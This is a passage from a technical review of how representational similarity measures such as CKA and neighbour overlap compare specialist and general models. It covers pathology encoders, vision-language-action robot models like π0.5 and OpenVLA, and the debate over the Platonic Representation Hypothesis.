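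These correlations can't be compared directly with the CKA scores for X-rays. A single general model is also a weak reference, and DINOv2 is smaller than most of the specialists. Testing a second general model would show whether general models resemble each other more than they resemble the specialists on these patches, or whether DINOv2 is unusual.

The similarity between specialist models may not come from knowledge of disease. In Prov-GigaPath, two patches from the same slide are closer than two patches from different slides about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent in DINOv2. In the pathology models, two patches from the same type of cancer but different slides are closer than two patches from different cancers only 56 to 61 per cent of the time. These percentages are converted from the effect size that Mishra and Lotter report, Cliff's delta, which is the share of cases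 in which the between-group distance is larger minus the share in which it is smaller.

Slides differ in staining, so the researchers adjusted the colours of every patch to a common standard and repeated the analysis. The effect of the slide fell by 5.5 to 20.5 per cent, depending on the model, but the correlations between models barely changed. Stain colour therefore explains little of the agreement. Other properties of a slide, such as its scanner or the patient's tissue, could still explain it. Shuffling one model's patches within each slide would test this. If the correlation stayed almost as high, the agreement would come mainly from differences between slides.

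The weak effect of disease is surprising because pathology models generally classify tumours well. Mishra and Lotter point out that some combinations of features may still be stable for each tumour type. Distances, like linear CKA, depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance, while a classifier can detect the disease from a direction with little variance.

### From a language model to a robot controller

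A vision-language-action model (VLA) converts camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The VLA π0.5 comes from several rounds of further training of Gemma, Google's language model. Adding vision to Gemma produced the VLM PaliGemma, and π0.5 is built on PaliGemma.

Friedman, Gupta and colleagues, in a paper listed among the Interplay Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, made a matched comparison of the first step in a later generation, from the language model Gemma2-2B to PaliGemma2-3B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to a recognisable property of the input. The autoencoders were trained on Gemma's activations and reconstructed PaliGemma's poorly. Across 26 layers, 37 per cent of the features were less active in PaliGemma. PaliGemma also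 activated far fewer features for text alone than when it had an image.

Features that are less active in PaliGemma aren't necessarily lost, since some may matter mainly for kinds of text that its inputs didn't contain. The result is also not equivalent to a low CKA score. If adding vision had only rotated Gemma's representation, CKA would still be 1, but the dictionary would fail because its directions would no longer match.

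To turn a VLM into a VLA, developers train it on recordings that pair images and an instruction with the movement the robot made. In both models described here, a movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and represents each interval with a token, so it outputs a movement as seven tokens. π0.5 instead has a second, smaller transformer, called an action expert, that uses PaliGemma's activations at every layer. The action expert produces 50 movements at once, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps.

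### How image and text representations drift

*VLA-Trace* follows π0.5 and OpenVLA through three stages: the general VLM, the VLA after its initial robot training, and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks. Every pair of stages is a matched comparison. The study calls its score "drift CKA", although a high score means little drift.

In π0.5, the text representations changed much more than the image representations. In OpenVLA, the text representations stayed similar, while the image representations and the average over all tokens changed. So robot training doesn't always affect the same kind of token.

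The study has no shuffled or random baseline, as its authors acknowledge. Chance may be a minor problem here, since Grant and colleagues, whose work on VLAs is described below, found a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of π0.5's action expert and only 0.02 after shuffling. But the text scores are based on less varied data than the image scores. LIBERO has just 40 tasks, so the text representations come from at most 40 different instructions, however many images the researchers used. The researchers also mention leaving out the start-of-text token only for π0.5's first stage. If the later stages include it, that token could account for some of the apparent change in the text representations.

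To test how much the models rely on the text and the images, the researchers blocked attention from the action tokens to one or the other. The table shows the success rate over 200 attempts on each of LIBERO's four task groups.

| Model | Condition | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Intact | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| | Text blocked | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
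| | Images blocked | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Intact | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| | Text blocked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Images blocked | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

OpenVLA depends completely on its text representations, which robot training left mostly unchanged. In π0.5, the text representations changed most, but the action tokens usually don't depend on them. Blocking only the words of the instruction lowered π0.5's performance by 1.3 points on average, so most of the loss on long tasks seems to come from blocking the formatting tokens around those words.

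π0.5 does use its instructions. When Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave it an empty instruction in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, its success on the Goal tasks, which share one scene, fell from 90 to 6 per cent. Image and text tokens can attend to each other in π0.5, so the instruction probably reaches the action expert through the image tokens. When *VLA-Trace* blocked this attention, success on the Goal tasks fell to 11.5 per cent. Drift CKA shows that the text representations changed, but finding the instruction's route requires the blocking experiments.

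### OpenVLA with two kinds of output

Grant and colleagues also compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, a version that directly predicts the seven numbers for eight movements at once. Both have the same vision encoder and a Llama-2 language model with 32 layers, so this is closest to comparing two specialists from one base. They gave both models 50 images from each group of LIBERO tasks, averaged the activations over the images at every layer, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. They did the same with 30 images for four OFT models, each fine-tuned on a different group of tasks.

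| Layer | OpenVLA and OFT | OFT models for different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 | |
| 16–28 | 0.980–0.997 | 0.998–0.999 at layer 16 |
| 31 | 0.917–0.938 | 0.973–0.992 |

They conclude that fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the language model and left the early and middle layers intact. The cosine of two averages can't show that the early and middle layers were unchanged, because it compares only the centres of the representations, which CKA removes. In the earlier example of centring, two models shared a column in which every page scored 10 but otherwise marked unrelated properties. Their averages are identical, so the cosine is 1, but their CKA is 0. Conversely, adding the same vector to every input's representation in one model would lower the cosine and leave CKA at 1.

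Values above 0.999 in the early layers could therefore occur even if the images' representations had moved relative to one another, particularly if a few entries are very large for every input. The drop at the last layer shows that something changed there, but the change could be the same shift for every image. CKA on the same recordings would settle both questions, although with only 50 images it would need to be the debiased version.

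The second column of the table suggests that the form of the output matters more than the subject of the training, and Grant and colleagues say that the action head reshapes late layers more than the choice of tasks does. But the four groups of tasks come from the same simulator and are much more alike than, say, X-rays and invoices. OFT also differs from OpenVLA in attention as well as output, because its image and text tokens can attend to each other in both directions. A better test would train two copies of one VLM on the same robot recordings with the same attention pattern, one to write the movements as tokens and the other to predict them as numbers. Each copy's CKA with the base model could then be compared with that of a medical model made from the same VLM.

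The output format seems to affect how much disturbance a model tolerates. Grant and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In OpenVLA, the reconstruction preserved 87 to 96 per cent of the variance, but the model failed every task unless the replaced layer was the last. They explain that a small error can move a number into the wrong one of the 256 steps, and that errors build up over the seven tokens. In OFT, the same kind of replacement reduced success from 95 per cent to an average of 80.

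### One instruction, several encodings

VLAs with unrelated origins can contain the same information but encode it differently. Grant and colleagues found that linear probes can identify the instruction in all of the language-guided VLAs they tested. To find out how the models encode the instruction, they replaced it with filler words and tried to restore its effect by editing the activations.

In π0.5, adding a single direction to all the instruction tokens at layer 2 produced 113 successes in 150 attempts, compared with 12 with no edit and 6 with a random direction of the same size. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, failed in all 150 attempts with a single direction but succeeded in 26 of 50 with a separate correction for each token position. For OFT, separate corrections produced 8 successes in 30 attempts, compared with 6 with no edit and 30 with the true instruction.

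These edits restored a goal the model had already carried out in the same scene, so they don't show full control over its behaviour. They are still a reason not to infer from successful probes that models encode instructions in the same way. A researcher who found π0.5's single direction and looked for a counterpart in SmolVLA would wrongly conclude that the instruction was missing.

### Which layers change

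Outside OCR, the evidence that specialisation mainly affects late layers is thin, consisting of the cosine similarities for OpenVLA and a small decline in MedVLThinker's probe accuracy in late layers. *VLA-Trace* averages its drift scores over layers, so it does not show which layers changed. The pattern is plausible, since Kornblith and colleagues found it in image classifiers, but those were small networks trained separately.

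*CausalDriveBench* (2026) sets out a more suitable method for comparing two self-driving models with the VLMs they came from: Alpamayo-1.5-10B with Cosmos-Reason-2, and OpenREAD with Qwen3-VL-8B. It computes linear CKA between each driving model and its parent at every layer, which is possible because the driving model inherits its parent's layers one for one. It also measures how many directions the activations occupy at each layer, and how much the predicted next token changes from one layer to the next. Readers can use these measurements to check whether a high CKA comes from a layer with very few active directions, and whether a drop in CKA coincides with the layer where the prediction stabilises.

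### When an average stays the same and the robot fails

Nearly every CKA score based on averaged tokens could miss differences between tokens that affect a model's behaviour, as an experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests. π0.5's action expert processes 50 action tokens at a time. The researchers averaged the activations of these tokens, passed the average through a sparse autoencoder, and put the same reconstructed vector back in all 50 positions. The reconstruction preserved more than 95 per cent of the variance, so the averaged vectors would look almost identical before and after. But success on LIBERO fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. When they reconstructed each token separately, it fell only to 81.3 per cent.

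π0.5 apparently uses the differences between tokens to identify which phase of a movement it is in, such as approaching an object or letting go of it. SmolVLA performed almost as well with averaging, with a success rate of 66.4 per cent against 67.3 per cent before. So averaging can discard information that is essential to one specialist but unimportant to another with the same job.

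## When similarity is evidence of universality

Universality is the claim that a task requires one particular internal organisation. A high CKA score between a specialist and a general VLM can support the weakest form of this claim by itself, but the stronger forms need other evidence.

### Five claims of rising strength

| Claim about separately trained models | What CKA can contribute |
|---|---|
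| They are more alike than chance | Enough alone, if debiased or compared with shuffled pairings |
| They give each input the same neighbours | Little, because close neighbours often depend on small components |
| They have the same overall geometry | A necessary condition, since the same geometry implies a score of 1, but a score near 1 may leave out small components |
| They use the same features or mechanisms | Nothing direct |
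| They become more alike as they improve | A trend across many models, if the chance level is corrected for |

Shi and colleagues formally rank such criteria by strictness. Two models that agree exactly on every distance between inputs also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on each input's neighbours. But two models can agree on every neighbour even though their geometry differs, for example if one compresses long distances more than short ones.

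This ordering applies only to exact agreement. If two models share one component that accounts for half of their variance, their CKA can be 0.98, yet pages with similar positions along that component may have unrelated neighbours in the two models. The last two claims also don't fit neatly into the ordering, because models can reach the same geometry by different computations, and models that improve may converge on the same neighbours without converging on the same geometry.

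### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They first grouped 78 vision models by how well each adapted to new visual tasks, then measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The capable models represented the photographs in very similar ways, while the weak ones varied more.

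Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its ten nearest neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's ten nearest neighbours for the image. The highest overlap was 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

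They found that CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. Specialising the CLIP models by fine-tuning them to classify images reduced this agreement.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world of discrete events, in which each event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events produce the same one. Consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together. With enough data and capacity, it gives observations a and b the dot product

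f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c.

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and c is a constant. Because images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. A vision network and a language network therefore have the same Gram matrix, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA would be exactly 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof is about all distances, whereas the evidence from real models is about neighbours.

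*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov et al., 2024) reports a CKA score of 0.72 between the vision model DINOv2 and a separately trained sentence encoder on 5,000 captioned photographs. Shuffling all the captions lowered the score to 0.01, so chance explains almost none of the similarity.

Shuffling only 20 per cent of the captions lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.46. This steep fall matches the share of photograph pairs left intact, so it need not reflect sensitivity to detail. If 80 per cent of photographs keep their captions, both captions are in place for only 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the pairs, and 64 per cent of 0.72 is 0.46.

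Maniparambil and colleagues also matched captions to images without training either model. They took some correctly paired examples, which the method requires, added new images with their captions in scrambled order, and searched for the order that gave the highest CKA. Matching improved greatly when they first rescaled the representations, mainly by giving every feature the same variance. Some of the information that identifies an individual caption therefore probably lies in directions that have little effect on ordinary linear CKA.

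Agreement between vision and language models also depends on the layers and content being compared. He and colleagues found that agreement was low in the earliest layers and highest in the middle to late ones. Reducing each caption to its nouns lowered agreement moderately, and scrambling the word order lowered it most. Averaging the representations of up to about ten captions per photograph raised it. Agreement with the prompt was also higher for generated pictures that people preferred than for ones they rejected. He and colleagues conclude that the models share fine distinctions in meaning, but a preferred picture may simply show more of the things the prompt names.

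### A statistical model of what models share

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of how neighbours can agree while geometry differs. They write a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise.

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, such as a table or a stamp on a scanned page. This list is the same for every model. M(X) is a list of how strongly a particular model represents each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A assigns each attribute a direction in activation space.

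If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs' representations is roughly a sum with one term for each attribute they share, and each term is the product of that attribute's strengths in the two inputs. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every good model. The exact distances depend on the strengths, which vary with architecture and training objective.

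The guarantee for neighbours holds only when the strengths are within a limited range. Toy models A and C from the four-page example represent the same two properties with reversed weights, and no page keeps its nearest neighbour. Specialisation could similarly lead a document model to give more weight to tables and less to colour than its base does. CKA would then fall even though both models still represented the same attributes.

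Bangachev and colleagues tested parts of this account. They used sparse autoencoders to extract a few active features per input from each model, and these sparse representations were typically more similar across models than the original ones. They compared which inputs had similar sets of features, not whether individual features matched, so the result isn't direct evidence of shared features. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which the account predicts if more training examples mean less noise.

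### Broad agreement without detailed agreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia comparison with many more candidates for each neighbour. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8 per cent. Two vision models or two language models still shared 35 to 62 per cent in such large collections. When the neighbourhood was set to 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

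Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input, so the same measure tests finer distinctions. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories but not details.

Koepke and colleagues' results on labelled photographs suggest that a high CKA score can reflect agreement in only a few components. With captions of up to 500 words, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by the rank correlation of all distances. Three components carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. With only those three, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. The smaller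 components weren't just noise, because adding them kept bringing each model closer to its own full representation.

Some of their other figures don't fit a simple division into shared categories and unshared details. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement among vision models. For category averages, it was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar vision models. Relative to agreement among vision models, vision and language therefore agreed about as well on details as on categories.

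Researchers also disagree about what converges as models improve. In the calibrated reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, a clear trend remained only for neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, a global structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. The share of links that two models had in common rose with capability, even after calibration, but the trend flattened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths.

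They take this as evidence of global convergence, but most of the shared links may be local. The tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models.

### Misalignment that scale may not remove

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that vision and language representations differ because their data differ, so larger models won't close the gap. Two photographs of birds on branches can look very different and have almost the same caption. For about 2 per cent of the pairs of captioned photographs they examined, the cosine similarity of the images differed from that of the captions by more than 0.4.

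On average, the gap between vision and language similarities was roughly three times the gap between two models of the same modality. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the same-modality figures come from two sizes of one model family, and the gap between DINOv3 and CLIP's vision encoder, which both take images, was more than three times the vision-language gap. The measure apparently depends a good deal on how widely each model's cosines are spread, whereas CKA would ignore a constant offset or overall scale in them.

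They also tested 15,455 analogies of the kind "king is to queen as man is to woman", averaging several photographs to represent each concept in a vision model. Language models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, and vision models less than 45 per cent. By the paper's theorem, missing analogies in vision rule out an exact linear map from language to vision, but not a map from vision to language, which is the direction a VLM's connector works in.

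The best evidence in the paper is functional. Gideoni and colleagues used a connector to join an image classifier to a language model, and left a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, out of the paired training data. Both models had already learned these concepts, so if their representations matched in detail, the connector should have transferred the missing concepts too. A model with 7 billion parameters identified them in 21.5 per cent of test images, compared with 87.3 per cent after training on the full data. In a small captioning model whose two halves stayed frozen, the figures were 1.2 and 84.0 per cent.

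They then trained 37 VLMs that differed only in how their vision encoders had been pretrained. The VLMs whose encoders shared more neighbours with the language model did better on four tests of common VLM failures, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. Gideoni and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but accept that partial alignment probably exists.

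### Weak models and short captions

Defenders of convergence can reply that these experiments underestimate it. Huh and colleagues expected agreement to be limited by the information that two inputs share and by each model's capacity. A ten-word caption omits most of what a photograph shows, and they found that more detailed captions raised agreement.

Koepke and colleagues confirmed that longer captions help, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below the level between vision models. That level may be too high a ceiling, since one pair they count as different families is DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of one design. Short captions therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

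The researchers also tested whether stronger models would close the gap, using 55 language models. Agreement with DINOv2 levelled off for recent models when they were ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but kept rising somewhat when they were ranked by how well they predicted text or completed everyday scenarios. Because the set of vision models was fixed, better vision models might still restore the trend.

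Neither side's argument in this dispute applies directly to document VLMs. A specialist and a general VLM receive the same page, so neither a poor caption nor differences between images and text can explain a low score. Models of the same modality also have far more similar representations than models of different modalities, so a fairly high score between two VLMs is normal for competent models and isn't evidence of anything particular to documents.

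### From a high score to a single representation

Suppose a document specialist and a general VLM score 0.95. To conclude that the task imposes one representation, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The score reflects broad agreement, not chance or one or two large components.
2. The models reached this agreement independently.
3. They learned it, so it doesn't come from the test images or their categories alone.
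4. Other representations were available to both models, and the demands of the task ruled them out.

The rival explanations below attack the last three premises. Each predicts an observation that universality doesn't.

| Rival explanation | Expected if it is right | Expected if the task imposes the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry | The score drops for models that inherit no parameters from a common source | It stays high |
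| Common training data or teachers | Agreement is worse on kinds of page that only one developer used | It is equally good once both models read them well |
| Common image statistics | Untrained copies score nearly as high | Trained models score much higher |
| Shared categories | Agreement disappears within one kind of page | It persists |
| Limited capacity | Larger versions of both models agree less | They agree as much or more |
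| Common training recipe | Models with other objectives or training methods agree less | They agree as much |

The published OCR scores don't establish broad agreement, because a single large component could produce them. The results for vision and language models show that this problem also occurs beyond scanned pages.

Similarity is evidence of universality only if the models are independent. olmOCR 2 and its base are not, because one was fine-tuned from the other. Huangfu and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models keep their base's reading heads, which shows that training conserved a mechanism, not that two models converged on it. PaddleOCR-VL has a separate origin, but its developers used general models to label some of its training data. Models may agree better on common words because they learn common things more accurately and so approach the same truth, or because common things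 appear in both training sets. Testing the models on a type of form that one developer collected in bulk and the other hardly used would help to separate these explanations.

A language model never receives pixels, so brightness and layout can't produce its agreement with a vision model unless the captions describe them. For documents, researchers could compare a VLM's representation of a page image with a text-only model's representation of the transcription. The pages would need similar amounts of text, because otherwise the models could agree only because both represent text length. Differences between categories can't explain all the agreement between vision and language models, because much of it persists within single categories of photograph.

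Small models may look alike because they lack the capacity for distinctive solutions, whereas Huh and colleagues predict that large models will be the most alike. The evidence on model size is mixed and doesn't come from VLMs.

A common training recipe is harder to rule out as an explanation for similarity. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction step can undo any invertible change to the compressed representation, so the task doesn't determine the representation's geometry. They trained pairs of networks from different starting values by ordinary gradient descent. None of the 48 pairs at any finite amount of data reached a CKA of 0.99, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data.

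When they added weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, pairs met that standard reliably with 4,096 or more examples. The task was the same in both cases and the training method determined whether the geometry agreed, so near-perfect agreement needn't come from the task. The size of this effect in VLMs is unknown, because a threshold of 0.99 is strict and several of their predictions failed in nonlinear networks trained on small synthetic images.

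Huh and colleagues expect convergence among models that have to do many things well, but they expect that special-purpose systems might find shortcuts and fail to converge. A high CKA score for a narrow specialist would therefore go beyond what their hypothesis predicts. OCR specialists are a poor test of this, because most had broad training before they specialised.

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would cover only how the models arrange inputs like those tested. He and colleagues note that similarity does not prove that the models process inputs in the same way or that one could replace the other, and they call for interventions on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that, without a criterion for what a model's states represent, the convergence hypothesis may count spurious correlation as genuine representation.

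### Specialists that resemble a general model as much as each other

In both Bouwens's comparison of OCR models and Bouaziz and colleagues' comparison of X-ray encoders, the most similar pair included the general model. This pattern would arise if all competent models shared a common structure, because specialisation would then change little.

An insensitive score would also produce this result. Suppose two specialists represent the amount of text on a page and the type of table identically, and the amount of text has nine times the variance. The general model represents the amount of text in the same way but has an unrelated property in place of the type of table. The specialists score 1 with each other and 81/82, or 0.99, with the general model. The general model doesn't represent the type of table at all, yet the gap is only 0.01, about the size of the sampling error estimated for Bouwens's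 scores.

A third possibility is that the models are similar because they share a training recipe. Ciernik and colleagues found high CKA scores among image-text models, which suggests that VLMs built on such encoders could resemble one another whether or not they specialise.

Removing the largest components would help to separate the first two explanations. If the specialists then agree with each other much more than with the general model, those components were masking the effect of specialisation in the original score. If all three still agree equally well, insensitivity to small components isn't the reason for their similarity. Results from the pathology encoders suggest that the measure may matter, because a rank correlation of distances separated most of them from a general model. But those encoders also differ from the OCR models in their images and training, so the measure may not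 be the cause.

Testing whether the training method affects similarity more than the subject of the images requires models that vary the two separately. Bouaziz and colleagues' X-ray study would need only one more encoder, trained with BYOL on everyday photographs. If the two BYOL encoders had a higher CKA score with each other than the two X-ray encoders do, the training method would matter more than the subject.
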